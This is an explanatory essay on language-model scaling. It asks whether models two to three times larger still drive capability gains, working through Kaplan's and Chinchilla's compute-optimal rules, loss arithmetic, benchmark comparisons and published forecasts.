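# Whether language models two to three times larger are the main path to further capability gains

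## Background: model size, training data, compute and loss

A large language model is a neural network that computes how likely each possible continuation of a text is. Chatbots and coding agents run on such models. Developers have improved them in several ways at once, and for a while the most visible was making them larger. *Machine Learning Model Sizes and the Parameter Gap* (Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues, 2022) found that language models grew by five orders of magnitude between 2018 and 2022. In March 2022, researchers at the AI laboratory DeepMind published evidence that the largest models were already too large for the computing power used to train them. Some forecasters concluded that doubling or tripling model size again was not the main way to improve them further. Whether they were right depends partly on what "larger" means.

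### What a language model learns to do

A program called a tokenizer first cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) used a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, and its web-page dataset averaged about 1.4 tokens per word. Given the tokens so far, the model assigns every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. Multiplying the probabilities it assigned to the tokens that appear in a passage gives the probability of the whole passage.

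The probabilities depend on the model's parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the network. The number of parameters, N, is the model's size. The parameters start out random. During training, an algorithm compares each prediction with the token that actually came next and adjusts the parameters slightly to make that token more probable. D is the number of tokens the model processes in training, including repeats.

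For the transformer, the network design that all the models below share, Kaplan and colleagues give a handy estimate: N is about 12 × the number of layers × the square of the network's width. GPT-3, the OpenAI model that Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, introduced, has 96 layers and a width of 12,288. The estimate comes to 174 billion, against an official 175 billion. (It leaves out the table that turns tokens into lists of numbers.)

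Developers first pretrain a language model to predict the next token over a huge body of text. This produces a base model, which continues text well but is awkward to use, so developers then post-train it. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) divides post-training into fine-tuning on example answers, tuning to human preferences, and reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics and code. Using the trained model is called inference.

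### Loss, worked by hand

Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts. Take the sentence "The kettle is boiling" and suppose that each word is one token. A model gives "The" a probability of 0.10 as the opening, "kettle" 0.01 after that, "is" 0.40 and "boiling" 0.25. The loss on each token is the negative natural logarithm of its probability:

- The: −ln 0.10 = 2.303
- kettle: −ln 0.01 = 4.605
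- is: −ln 0.40 = 0.916
- boiling: −ln 0.25 = 1.386

The sum is 9.210, and dividing by four tokens gives a loss of 2.303 nats per token (a nat is the unit for natural logarithms). Half of the total comes from "kettle", the one surprising word. A better model that gave "kettle" a probability of 0.02 and the other tokens the same probabilities as before would have a loss of 2.13.

Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, which in this case is exactly 10. On average, the model's predictions were about as good as a random guess among ten equally likely tokens. The loss is also called log-perplexity because it is the natural logarithm of the perplexity.

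*Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B* (Smith, Patwary and colleagues, 2022) reports the loss of the MT-NLG model on text held back from training. The loss was 3.15 after the first billion tokens, 2.31 after 12 billion and 1.85 at the end, after 270 billion. These losses correspond to perplexities of roughly 23, 10 and 6.4. The loss fell more over the first 12 billion tokens than over the next 258 billion. It can never reach zero, because no model can predict human writing perfectly.

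Loss values depend on the tokenizer, so comparing models with different vocabularies requires a correction. A lower loss also does not guarantee a more useful model. The blog essay *Thoughts on Chinchilla* (2023) cites an example from Google's report on its PaLM 2 models. With equal training compute, a model with 9.5 billion parameters reached a lower loss than one with 16.1 billion, but the larger model did better on practical tests.

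### Training compute and the fixed budget

Training compute, C, is the total number of arithmetic operations in a training run, not the number per second. It is measured in FLOPs, where one FLOP is one operation on decimal numbers.

A simple approximation ties C to the other two quantities. To predict one token, the computer uses each parameter in one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2N operations. It then has to work backwards through the network to find how each parameter should change, and this costs about twice as much, another 4N. The total is 6N per token, and over D tokens:

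C ≈ 6ND

GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, so its C was about 3.2 × 10²³ FLOP. *Thoughts on Chinchilla* calculates that 64 Nvidia H100 chips running for a week at half their peak speed deliver 1.9 × 10²² FLOP and cost about $43,000 at $4 per chip-hour. Training GPT-3 would take the same chips about sixteen weeks. The formula is rough. It gives 5.0 × 10²³ FLOP for DeepMind's 280-billion-parameter model Gopher, while *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) reports 5.8 × 10²³.

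Rearranging the formula gives D ≈ C/6N. For a fixed compute budget, doubling N halves D, because each token takes twice as much compute to process. Gopher has 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. By this formula, the same compute could have trained a model with 560 billion parameters on 150 billion tokens, or one with 140 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens. Brown and colleagues report that a small version of GPT-3 with about 3 billion parameters took roughly the same compute as RoBERTa-Large, an earlier model with 355 million parameters that was trained on more tokens.

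Inference skips the backward pass, so a model with N parameters needs about 2N floating-point operations per token. A model with three times the parameters therefore needs about three times the compute for every token it reads or writes. With roughly the same compute, a developer could let the smaller model write three times as much. This tradeoff becomes important when models produce long chains of reasoning before they answer.

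All of this holds for dense models, which use every parameter for every token. A mixture of experts contains many blocks of parameters and routes each token through only a few of them. Its compute depends on the parameters each token passes through, called active parameters, and its total parameter count can be far higher. Google's Switch Transformer had reached 1.7 trillion parameters this way by 2021. Villalobos and colleagues excluded such models when they compared size with training compute, because they scale so differently from dense models. The total parameter count of a mixture of experts is hard to interpret without knowing how many parameters are active.

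### The rule that the field followed from 2020

If N and D draw on the same compute budget, some split between them must give the lowest loss. To find it, Kaplan and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, trained many models, from under a thousand parameters to 1.5 billion. They found that loss falls as a power law in each resource, as long as the other resources aren't limiting. Under that condition, doubling N lowers the loss by about 5%.

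They also found that larger models learn more from each token. It therefore pays to train a very large model and stop early, well before its loss levels off. Compared with the usual habit of training almost to the end, they calculated, a developer could reach the same loss with 2.7 times more parameters and 65% less compute. The optimal split followed

N ∝ C^0.73 and D ∝ C^0.27

"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" concluded that ten times more compute should go into a model about five times larger, trained on only about twice as many tokens. "Big models may be more important than big data," it said. The paper acknowledged that it had no theory to explain its scaling laws. Others went on to build models more than a hundred times larger than any it had tested.

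OpenAI acted on the result at once. Citing it, Brown and colleagues trained "much larger models on many fewer tokens than is typical", including GPT-3, which was ten times larger than any earlier dense language model. Some researchers had doubted that scaling up was the right approach, because a recent doubling of model size had brought a gain of just 1.5% on LAMBADA, a test of guessing the last word of a passage. GPT-3 beat the previous best on that test by 8 percentage points.

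*Scaling Language Models* (Rae, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2021) presented Gopher, and Microsoft and Nvidia built MT-NLG. *Pathways Language Model (PaLM)* (Narang and Chowdhery, 2022) announced Google's PaLM, a dense model with 540 billion parameters. The catalogue *Transformer models* (2023) lists 780 billion tokens of training data for PaLM, while DeepMind's researchers give 768 billion.

| Model | Parameters (N) | Training tokens (D) | Tokens per parameter | Compute (6ND, FLOP) |
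|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 | 3.2 × 10²³ |
| Gopher (2021) | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.1 | 5.0 × 10²³ |
| MT-NLG (2022) | 530 billion | 270 billion | 0.5 | 8.6 × 10²³ |
| PaLM (2022) | 540 billion | 780 billion | 1.4 | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |

DeepMind was not forced into its choice by a lack of text, since Gopher's 300 billion training tokens were only 12.8% of the collection its developers had assembled. Scaling up from GPT-3 by Kaplan's rule, a model with MT-NLG's compute would have had roughly 360 billion parameters and 390 billion training tokens, so MT-NLG was too big even by that standard. PaLM had fewer parameters and more tokens than the rule would give for its compute. All four models were trained on fewer than two tokens per parameter, while DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla experiment put the best ratio at about 20.

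### What "two to three times larger" can mean

Someone who says the next model should be three times larger may mean any of three projects, which differ greatly in cost.

One way to build a model three times larger is to triple the parameters and keep the data the same, which also triples the compute. MT-NLG nearly did this relative to GPT-3. Smith and colleagues describe it as having three times GPT-3's parameters, and it trained on slightly fewer tokens. Without any worked examples in the prompt, MT-NLG scored 0.4 points higher than GPT-3 on LAMBADA, about one point higher on each of two common-sense tests (HellaSwag and PiQA), and nearly three points higher on a third, Winogrande. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, the score rose from 60.5% to 78.2%. The two models trained on different mixtures of text, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size. Apart from BoolQ,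 though, these are modest gains for almost three times the compute. Kaplan's power law predicts modest gains, since tripling the parameters lowers the loss by at most 8%, and by less when data are the bottleneck.

A developer can also triple the parameters and the data together, which keeps the number of tokens per parameter constant. Since C is proportional to the product of N and D, compute then rises ninefold (doubling both raises it fourfold). A GPT-3 enlarged threefold in this way would have 525 billion parameters, train on 900 billion tokens and need about 2.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, slightly more than PaLM.

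A developer with three times the compute can choose how much to enlarge the model. Under Kaplan's rule, tripling compute multiplies the number of parameters (N) by 2.2. Splitting the increase equally between N and the number of training tokens (D) multiplies each by 1.7. A developer who wants a model that is cheap to run can keep N fixed and use all the extra compute to train on more tokens.

A person can doubt that training a larger model on the same data will help much and still expect large gains from tripling the compute. This distinction makes much of the disagreement about model size easier to follow.

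There are three main positions. The first expects progress to come mainly from smaller models with more training data and better methods. It starts from DeepMind's *An empirical analysis of compute-optimal large language model training* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022), which found that the models of early 2022 were "far too large for their compute budget". The second holds that larger pretrained models, with correspondingly more data and compute, still drive most of the gains. The third holds that the gains now come chiefly from post-training and longer reasoning at inference, and that the size of the base model is secondary. In October 2026, van Duijn and colleagues still listed as an open question whether pretraining or post-training matters more.

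## The case that models were already too large

In early 2022 the standard advice was still Kaplan's recommendation to put most of any extra compute into parameters. Hoffmann and colleagues tested it by training over 400 language models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters and 5 billion to 500 billion training tokens. They concluded that parameters and tokens should grow in equal proportion, so a developer who doubles the parameters should also double the tokens.

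### How 400 training runs led to a different rule

Part of the disagreement with Kaplan and colleagues comes from the learning rate, the setting that controls how far each training step moves the parameters. Developers usually lower it during a run, since small steps near the end let the loss settle. Kaplan and colleagues used one schedule for all their models. Partway through a schedule that covers 130 billion tokens, the steps are still large, so the loss is higher than it would be in a run planned to end at that point. Short runs therefore seemed less useful than they are. The error was worst for small compute budgets, which allow only short runs. It made the best model size for those budgets look smaller than it was, so the best size appeared to rise steeply as budgets grew.

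Hoffmann and colleagues matched each learning-rate schedule to the length of its training run. Results got clearly worse when the schedule was more than 25% longer than the run. Most of their models had more than 500 million parameters, while many of Kaplan's had fewer than 100 million. They then used three methods to estimate the best split of compute between model size (N) and training data (D).

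In the first approach, the researchers trained models of various sizes, four times per size, with the longest run covering sixteen times as many tokens as the shortest. At each of 1,500 levels of compute, they noted which model had the lowest loss. Fitting curves to the sizes and token counts of those models gave N ∝ C^0.50 and D ∝ C^0.50.

The second method fixes the compute budget and varies model size. For each of nine budgets, from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 3 × 10²¹ FLOP, the researchers trained models of many sizes, giving the smaller ones more tokens so that every run used the same compute. Within each budget, the final loss fell as model size increased, then rose again, and the lowest point marked the best size. Models below that size had too few parameters to make good use of so much text, while models above it used up the budget before they had seen enough text. Across the nine budgets, the best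 number of parameters grew in proportion to compute raised to the power 0.49, and the best number of tokens to compute raised to the power 0.51. Repeating the method on two other datasets, one of web text and one of computer code, gave exponents of 0.50 and 0.53 for parameters.

For the third method they fitted a single formula to the final losses of all these runs, which gave exponents of 0.46 and 0.54.

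All three results are far from Kaplan's exponents of 0.73 and 0.27. With ten times the compute, an exponent of 0.50 gives a model 3.2 times larger, while Kaplan's rule gives one about five times larger. For the compute DeepMind spent on Gopher, which has 280 billion parameters, the three methods put the best size at 67 billion, 63 billion and 40 billion.

Hoffmann and colleagues also compared the two rules directly. For a budget of 10²¹ FLOP, Kaplan's rule gives an optimal size of 4.68 billion parameters, and the first of the new methods gives 2.86 billion. They trained one model close to each size, with the same depth-to-width ratio and batch size. The budget allows roughly 35 billion training tokens for the larger model and 60 billion for the smaller. The smaller model finished with the lower loss.

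The second method was a clean experiment, but its compute budgets were small. Gopher's budget was almost 200 times the largest of the nine, and a power law that holds over a few orders of magnitude can bend at larger budgets. Hoffmann and colleagues saw signs of such a bend in their own data, which suggested that the best models at large budgets might be even smaller than the power law predicted.

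### The fitted law, worked for Gopher

The formula from the third method is the most quoted result of the paper:

L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

L is the pretraining loss. The constant, 1.69, estimates the loss that even an ideal predictor would have. The second term is the penalty for having only N parameters, and the third is the penalty for training on only D tokens. Both penalties shrink slowly. Tripling N divides the parameter penalty by 3^0.34, or about 1.45, and tripling D divides the token penalty by 3^0.28, or about 1.36.

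For Gopher, with 280 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens, the terms are:

- unpredictability of the text: 1.690
- parameter penalty: 406.4/(2.8 × 10¹¹)^0.34 = 0.052
- token penalty: 410.7/(3.0 × 10¹¹)^0.28 = 0.251

The total is 1.993. About five sixths of what training could still have removed was due to the shortage of tokens.

Suppose DeepMind had three times the compute to improve Gopher. It could triple the parameters to 840 billion and keep the data the same. The parameter penalty would fall from 0.0521 to 0.0359, lowering the loss by 0.016 nats. Or it could keep the 280 billion parameters and triple the data to 900 billion tokens. The token penalty would fall from 0.2511 to 0.1846, lowering the loss by 0.067 nats. Both runs use the same compute, but the second lowers the loss about four times as much and produces a model that takes a third as much compute to run as the larger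 one.

Under Hoffmann's law, tripling Gopher's training data would reduce its loss more than any increase in parameters could. Even infinitely many parameters would remove only the 0.052 nats of loss that the law attributes to the model's finite size. Tripling the parameters would lower Gopher's loss by 0.8%, whereas Kaplan's power law allowed for a drop of up to 8% when data are plentiful.

This is the best argument for the forecast that models two or three times larger were not the way forward, but it depends heavily on the starting point. Gopher had far too many parameters for its training data. For a model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, close to what the first two methods recommend for Gopher's budget, the same formula gives a loss reduction of 0.026 nats from tripling the parameters and 0.043 from tripling the tokens. Adding data still helps more, partly because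 the third method favors smaller models than the other two do, but the ratio of the two reductions is now less than two, down from four for Gopher.

The third decimal place is not very reliable, because the published exponents are rounded and the research group Epoch AI, which later tried to replicate the result, found that the formula fitted the data poorly. But the first two methods, which do not use the formula, also imply that Gopher was about four times too large.

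### Chinchilla against Gopher

Hoffmann and colleagues tested the prediction at full scale by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. That is 20 tokens per parameter, compared with 1.1 for Gopher, which used the same total compute. They chose the upper end of their estimated range of 40 to 70 billion parameters partly because a smaller model would have needed even more text.

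Under the fitted law, using a quarter of the parameters raises Chinchilla's predicted loss by 0.031 nats, while using more than four times the tokens lowers it by 0.088. The predicted loss is therefore 1.937, a net improvement of 0.057 nats. This small drop in loss corresponds to a sizable difference on tests.

| Test (% correct) | Chinchilla, 70B | Gopher, 280B | GPT-3, 175B | MT-NLG, 530B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
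| MMLU, exam questions in 57 subjects | 67.6 | 60.0 | 43.9 | – |
| BIG-bench, 62 varied tasks | 65.1 | 54.4 | – | – |
| RACE-h, reading comprehension | 82.3 | 71.6 | – | – |
| Natural Questions, factual recall | 35.5 | 28.2 | 29.9 | – |
| LAMBADA, last word of a passage | 77.4 | 74.5 | 76.2 | 76.6 |
| BoolQ, yes-or-no reading questions | 83.7 | 79.3 | 60.5 | 78.2 |
| Winogrande, common sense | 74.9 | 70.1 | 70.2 | 73.0 |
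| HellaSwag, common sense | 80.8 | 79.2 | 78.9 | 80.2 |
| PIQA, physical common sense | 81.8 | 81.8 | 81.0 | 82.0 |

A group of 73 forecasters had predicted that the best MMLU score would reach 57.1% by June 2022 and 63.4% by June 2023. Chinchilla passed both marks in March 2022, using no more compute than Gopher. It also beat MT-NLG, a model with more than seven times its parameters, on every test in the table with scores for both models except PIQA, where it scored 0.2 points lower.

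The improvement was large on exams, reading and factual recall, where having read more text plausibly helps most, and small on two of the common-sense tests. Chinchilla did worse than Gopher on four of the 57 MMLU subjects, including college mathematics and formal logic, and on four BIG-bench tasks, including mathematical induction and logical arguments. These results are weak evidence that reasoning needs parameters more than it needs text. Chinchilla did better than Gopher on elementary mathematics, high-school mathematics and abstract algebra, and on college mathematics Chinchilla scored 32% and Gopher 37%, on a test where guessing gets 25%.

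Part of Chinchilla's lead over Gopher came from better training technique rather than the new balance between parameters and tokens. DeepMind also trained Chinchilla with a newer optimizer (the algorithm that adjusts the parameters), a more precise copy of the parameters, and a slightly different tokenizer and mixture of text. When Hoffmann and colleagues compared the old and new optimizer and precision settings on a model with 680 million parameters, the new settings clearly performed better. They could not measure how much better technique contributed at full scale, because they had only two comparable large runs.

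Leakage of test passages into the training data may also have distorted the results, since a model that reads over four times as much text is more likely to have seen those passages. Because of this concern, Hoffmann and colleagues put little weight on their pure text-prediction results, where Chinchilla beat Gopher on every subset of the Pile, a large collection of text. They relied more on MMLU and BIG-bench, where they considered leakage less of a concern.

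Neither problem makes Kaplan's rule correct. The small head-to-head run at 10²¹ FLOP used the same optimizer for both models, and the smaller one still did better. In the full-scale comparison, a model a quarter of Gopher's size was at least as good on almost every evaluation and needed a quarter of the compute to run.

### The forecast in its holders' words

The idea that model size would matter less is a little older than Chinchilla. According to The Decoder's news report *OpenAI*, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told about 250 people at an online meetup in 2021 that he expected GPT-4 to be not much larger than GPT-3 but to use far more compute. He expected progress to come mainly from better data, algorithms and fine-tuning, and said that many people would be surprised by how much more powerful AI could become without more parameters. He also said that OpenAI was not aiming for the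 100 trillion parameters then rumored for GPT-4. The account is second-hand, based on notes that a participant took at Altman's request.

If the notes are accurate, OpenAI's leadership had moved away from Kaplan's rule before DeepMind published anything. But the prediction about GPT-4 seems to have been wrong. A rough estimate by Epoch AI from December 2024 implies that GPT-4 had about 1.6 trillion parameters and its successor, GPT-4o, about an eighth as many.

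After Chinchilla, the argument could be made with numbers. In July 2022 the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist published *chinchilla's wild implications*, a widely read post arguing that data had replaced model size as the main constraint on language models. As calculations like the one above for Gopher show, when most of the removable loss comes from the token penalty, adding parameters reduces only the smaller part of that loss. Nostalgebraist also used Hoffmann's fitted values to suggest that developers might soon run out of text, which would limit the gains from training on more data.

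The most explicit forecast of model sizes came two months later. Nardo (2022), in *How should DeepMind's Chinchilla revise our AI forecasts?*, predicted "a discontinuous drop in N followed up by shallower growth". Nardo started from a dataset of 73 language models published between January 2018 and August 2022, of which 45 had figures for both parameters and tokens, and fitted trends to them. The forecast then assumed that total compute would keep growing as before, and that from April 2022 developers would split it as Hoffmann and colleagues advised. Converted into yearly growth, the fits are:

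| | Before April 2022 | After April 2022 (forecast) |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters (N) | 3.0 times a year | 2.4 times a year |
| Training tokens (D) | 2.3 times a year | 2.8 times a year |

At the changeover, the typical model shrinks to about a third of its size, from roughly 51 billion parameters to 17 billion.

The forecast of "shallower growth" still has the typical model growing by a factor of 2.4 each year, which would return it to its old size by the summer of 2023, about fifteen months after the drop. Nardo expected developers to keep building larger models, but with data growing slightly faster than parameters. Nardo also used an estimate from nostalgebraist that public text amounts to 3.2 trillion tokens. If that were a hard limit, the typical model would reach it in December 2023, and all further growth in compute would then have to go into parameters.

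Nardo wrote the report in a six-hour work trial for Epoch AI and called the data analysis "a bit simplistic", so the growth rates are rough. The reasons for expecting developers to switch have held up better than those figures. One was that Kaplan's rule had discouraged the experiments that could refute it, because a developer who believes that 300 billion tokens are enough will not test a trillion. Another was that Kaplan's formula wrongly implies that the loss falls toward zero as models and datasets grow.

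Training smaller models on more data could also have saved money. Nardo calculated that Google could have reached PaLM's loss with a quarter of the compute by training a 45-billion-parameter model on 1.75 trillion tokens, saving $9 million of a $12 million training bill. The calculation assumes that PaLM was trained on 585 billion tokens, but its developers reported 780 billion. With the reported figure, Hoffmann's law still implies a saving of around 70%.

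Altman returned to the subject in April 2023, a month after OpenAI released GPT-4. Meyer (2023), writing in *Fortune*, quotes him saying that AI had reached "the end of the era where it's gonna be these giant models". He added that OpenAI would "make them better in other ways" and that people should pay attention to what models can do instead of counting parameters. The Decoder reports that he compared parameter counts to clock speed, the number of cycles a chip runs per second, on which chip manufacturers competed in the 1990s and 2000s. Hardly anyone now knows the clock speed of the chip in their phone, he argued, although it is far more powerful than the older chips. Altman acknowledged that parameter counts might still go up.

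This remark became the best-known version of the forecast, but it is also the vaguest. "Other ways" could mean more data, as in nostalgebraist's argument, or better post-training, which is a different theory of progress. Altman gave no figures for how much larger future models would be. According to The Decoder, he has since said at Stanford that the data clearly support continued scaling. The two statements are compatible if scaling means more compute and more data, with parameters growing only as fast as those require.

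Neither Altman nor Nardo singled out a factor of two or three, so the claim that another doubling or tripling "is not the main path" is a paraphrase of a general view. Nardo gives the most precise version of that view, in which a normal year brings a model 2.4 times larger.

### Too large for the budget, or too large for the task?

DeepMind (2022) concluded that language models were too large for their compute budget. People often repeat this without the words "for their compute budget", which turns it into the much stronger claim that language models have more parameters than their tasks require. The experiment supports DeepMind's conclusion but does not test the stronger claim.

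Hoffmann and colleagues never proposed an upper limit on useful model size. They calculated how much compute and text each size would need before it became the best choice:

| Parameters | Training tokens needed | Compute needed (FLOP) | Multiple of Gopher's budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 67 billion | 1.5 trillion | 5.8 × 10²³ | 1 |
| 175 billion | 3.7 trillion | 3.9 × 10²⁴ | 7 |
| 280 billion | 5.9 trillion | 9.9 × 10²⁴ | 17 |
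| 520 billion | 11.0 trillion | 3.4 × 10²⁵ | 60 |
| 1 trillion | 21.2 trillion | 1.3 × 10²⁶ | 221 |

Gopher's 280 billion parameters would have suited a compute budget 17 times larger than the one it had. GPT-3 would have needed about twelve times the compute it received, and MT-NLG about forty times. But in Nardo's dataset, the compute used to train a typical language model rose nearly sevenfold a year. If the largest budgets kept the same pace, they would grow by a factor of 17 in about eighteen months and by a factor of 60 in a little over two years. A model size that is too large for one budget can therefore suit a later one, provided that developers can find enough training text.

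Under the fitted law, too, adding parameters always lowers the predicted loss for a fixed number of tokens, if only slightly. The law predicts that a model of Gopher's size trained on Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion tokens would have had a loss of 1.905, which is 0.031 nats lower than Chinchilla's, for four times the compute. Hoffmann and colleagues did not train that model. Their comparison shows that Chinchilla made better use of the same compute than Gopher did, but not how much a larger model would have gained from the same text.

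One of the separate arguments for the claim about tasks came from the same blogger, a year before the post on Chinchilla. In *larger language models may disappoint you*, nost (2021) argued that making models larger mostly serves to "de-noise" abilities that small ones already have. The main evidence was BERT-Large, which is about 500 times smaller than GPT-3. When fine-tuned on each task, BERT-Large did about as well on most of the tests in the GPT-3 paper as GPT-3 did with only some solved examples in its prompt. If a small model can do the work once trained for it, the extra parameters may have added less than the headlines suggested.

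That comparison changes both the size of the model and the method used to get it to perform. Fine-tuning adjusts a model to the task, while a prompted model has to infer the task from the prompt. At first nost thought nobody knew whether GPT-3 could do far more than prompting revealed or whether hundreds of times more parameters had brought very little improvement. In a note added to the post in November 2021, nost corrected this in part. Researchers had by then found a way of tuning prompts automatically that made GPT-type models about as good as BERT models of similar size on a standard set of language tests. But nost knew of no such result for a model as large as GPT-3, so the value of the extra parameters remained uncertain.

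Sara Hooker, then head of the research group Cohere For AI, similarly asked a seminar audience why models need to be "so big in the first place" and compared the pursuit of size to building a ladder to the moon, according to Harvard Magazine (2024). The article describes techniques that might provide some of the same benefits as size, such as activating only the parameters relevant to a given input. If they do, a model could be larger than necessary even with a perfect ratio of tokens to parameters. The Chinchilla experiment didn't test this possibility, because all its models were dense transformers trained in much the same way.

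A direct test of the second claim would be quite different from Hoffmann's. Researchers would train models of several sizes on the same large body of text, fine-tune each for a task, and find the size beyond which scores stop rising. That size would probably vary by task. The PIQA scores in the benchmark table suggest that such results would be hard to interpret. Greater size appeared to make little difference among four models with between 70 and 530 billion parameters, which all scored between 81% and 82%, even though the best specially trained system had already reached 90% and there was plenty of room for improvement. Chinchilla's extra text did not help either.

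The two claims also imply different decisions for a developer. Suppose a laboratory has a well-balanced model and its training budget grows ninefold. If the old models were too large only for their budgets, the laboratory should triple both the parameters and the tokens. If they were too large for their tasks, it should keep the model at its present size and spend the money elsewhere.

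## The case that larger pretrained models still drive progress

People who think larger pretrained models still drive progress would spend a ninefold larger budget on both more parameters and more text. DeepMind's evidence is no reason against enlarging Chinchilla if its training data grow too, because Chinchilla, unlike Gopher, was not too large for the amount of text it was trained on.

### Making a balanced model larger

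Of the 1.937 nats that Hoffmann's fitted law predicts for Chinchilla, the parameter penalty makes up 0.0835 and the token penalty 0.1632. For larger runs the same law predicts:

| Change to Chinchilla | Parameters | Tokens | Compute | Fall in loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double both | 140 billion | 2.8 trillion | 4 times | 0.046 |
| Triple both | 210 billion | 4.2 trillion | 9 times | 0.069 |
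| Nine times the tokens | 70 billion | 12.6 trillion | 9 times | 0.075 |
| Nine times the parameters | 630 billion | 1.4 trillion | 9 times | 0.044 |

Doubling or tripling both the size of a balanced model and its training data therefore lowers the loss by roughly 0.05 to 0.07 nats. Chinchilla's loss was lower than Gopher's by about the same amount, and it scored nearly eight points higher on the MMLU exams. Some of those points came from better training technique, and further reductions in loss may not raise test scores at the same rate. Still, a gain of this size would be easy to notice.

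Training the tripled Chinchilla would also be expensive. It would take 5.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about twice the compute used to train PaLM. At $4 per H100 chip-hour, the chip time would cost about $12 million.

One row of the table counts against larger models. A developer who kept Chinchilla at 70 billion parameters and spent all the extra compute on text would do slightly better than one who tripled both, and the resulting model would cost a third as much to run. The fitted law favors small models, and for nine times Chinchilla's compute its best size is only about 88 billion parameters. But the predicted gap between the two models is 0.006 nats, which is too small to trust from a formula that fitted its own data poorly. The split between parameters and tokens probably hardly matters across this range, and performance depends mostly on total compute. The smaller model needs three times as much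 text, however, so a developer who is short of text has a reason to train a larger one.

Returns also shrink with each step. Tripling both quantities again, to 630 billion parameters and 12.6 trillion tokens, would lower the loss by another 0.050 nats, and the run would take 81 times Chinchilla's compute.

Some strong believers in scaling did not expect parameter counts to keep rising. In *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, a 2022 essay on the two years since GPT-3, the pseudonymous writer gwern wrote that "the curves have not bent" but predicted that PaLM, with 540 billion parameters, would remain the largest dense transformer. gwern expected later models of about PaLM's size to get the training PaLM had lacked and to show new capabilities as a result.

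The arithmetic supports that forecast for only a couple of years. Tripling Chinchilla's size twice, and its training data in proportion, would make it larger than PaLM and require 81 times the compute. At the growth rate in Nardo's dataset, compute budgets would have grown that much in a little over two years. After that, balanced scaling calls for dense models larger than PaLM unless text runs short or developers prefer a cheaper design.

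### What a few hundredths of a nat can buy

The strength of this view depends on how much such small falls in loss matter. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, thinks they matter a great deal. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), he argues that most techniques in modern AI only harness an intelligence that comes from one simpler process, training a compressor on a very large body of data. He grants that modern AI looks from a distance like a collection of techniques for particular abilities.

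A compressor in this sense is the same thing as a predictor. An efficient code gives shorter labels to tokens that the model rates as more probable. A token with probability p takes about −log₂ p bits. A model with a loss of 0.99 nats per token could store a text in about 1.43 bits per token, and a model with a loss of 0.76 could store it in about 1.10, making the file 23% smaller.

Some of that saving comes from learning spelling, formatting and stock phrases, but some requires working things out. For example, a programmer's test for a function often includes the expected result, and a model can predict that result reliably only if it can work out what the function returns. Pachocki's argument depends on this kind of saving becoming more important as the easier savings run out.

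A larger pretrained model could plausibly become much better at reasoning while its overall loss barely falls. As gwern pointed out in 2022, memorized facts reduce the loss a lot, while correct reasoning helps with only an occasional token, so training rewards facts first. Suppose that one token in 500 depends on following an argument, and that a better model raises the probability of the right token from 5% to 50%. The loss falls by 2.3 nats on those tokens, but by less than 0.005 nats averaged over all tokens.

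A weakness of this argument is that average loss doesn't show which tokens improved. In the same example, a model could get the same 0.005-nat improvement by learning how a company's engineers name their variables.

A model can even have lower loss and be less accurate, because loss also depends on confidence. For example, one model might answer nine out of ten yes-or-no questions correctly but always give its preferred answer a probability of only 0.6, for a loss of 0.55. Another might answer only eight out of ten correctly, but give the right answer a probability of 0.95 when it succeeds and 0.4 when it fails, for a loss of 0.22. The German news site KIberblick mentions a January 2026 paper in which Google DeepMind researchers showed that a model with lower perplexity is not necessarily better.

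Jared Kaplan led the 2020 work on scaling laws and is now chief science officer of Anthropic, an AI company that competes with OpenAI. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool that developers can use to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. He also sees drawbacks in Pachocki's proposal to use it to set limits on AI development.

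### OpenAI's measurements

Pachocki backed the argument with figures that AI companies rarely release. OpenAI measured the log-perplexity of its base models on a fixed set of code from its own internal codebase, which it had held back from training. KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026) lists the main values and the abilities that Pachocki associates with them:

| Model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | What came with it, according to Pachocki |
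|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 2.7 | Fluent conversation, the basis of the first ChatGPT |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 2.5 | Usable step-by-step reasoning, the starting point for reasoning models |
| Recent models | below 0.8 | below 2.2 | Large advances in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| A newer model | about 0.76 | 2.1 | Groundbreaking results on open mathematical problems |

Pachocki recalls that soon after OpenAI switched to a model with a loss of around 0.76, solutions to long-open problems appeared one after another in a single thread on the company's internal chat. He expects more field-changing abilities to appear at a loss between 0.68 and 0.70, but he does not know which ones and suspects that nobody may be testing for them today.

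Pachocki also argues that loss is a better long-run measure of progress than tests of particular tasks. New models quickly reach top scores on such tests, so researchers have to replace them. Loss has remained the same measure for years, and in his view lower loss has been a reliable sign of new abilities.

"Announced" overstates what the table shows, because Pachocki paired the losses with abilities that people already knew about. The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. A forecast would need to specify both an ability and a loss in advance, but the prediction for 0.68 to 0.70 specifies only the loss. The four pairs are also in chronological order, so they cannot separate the effect of loss from everything else that improved between 2022 and 2026, including post-training.

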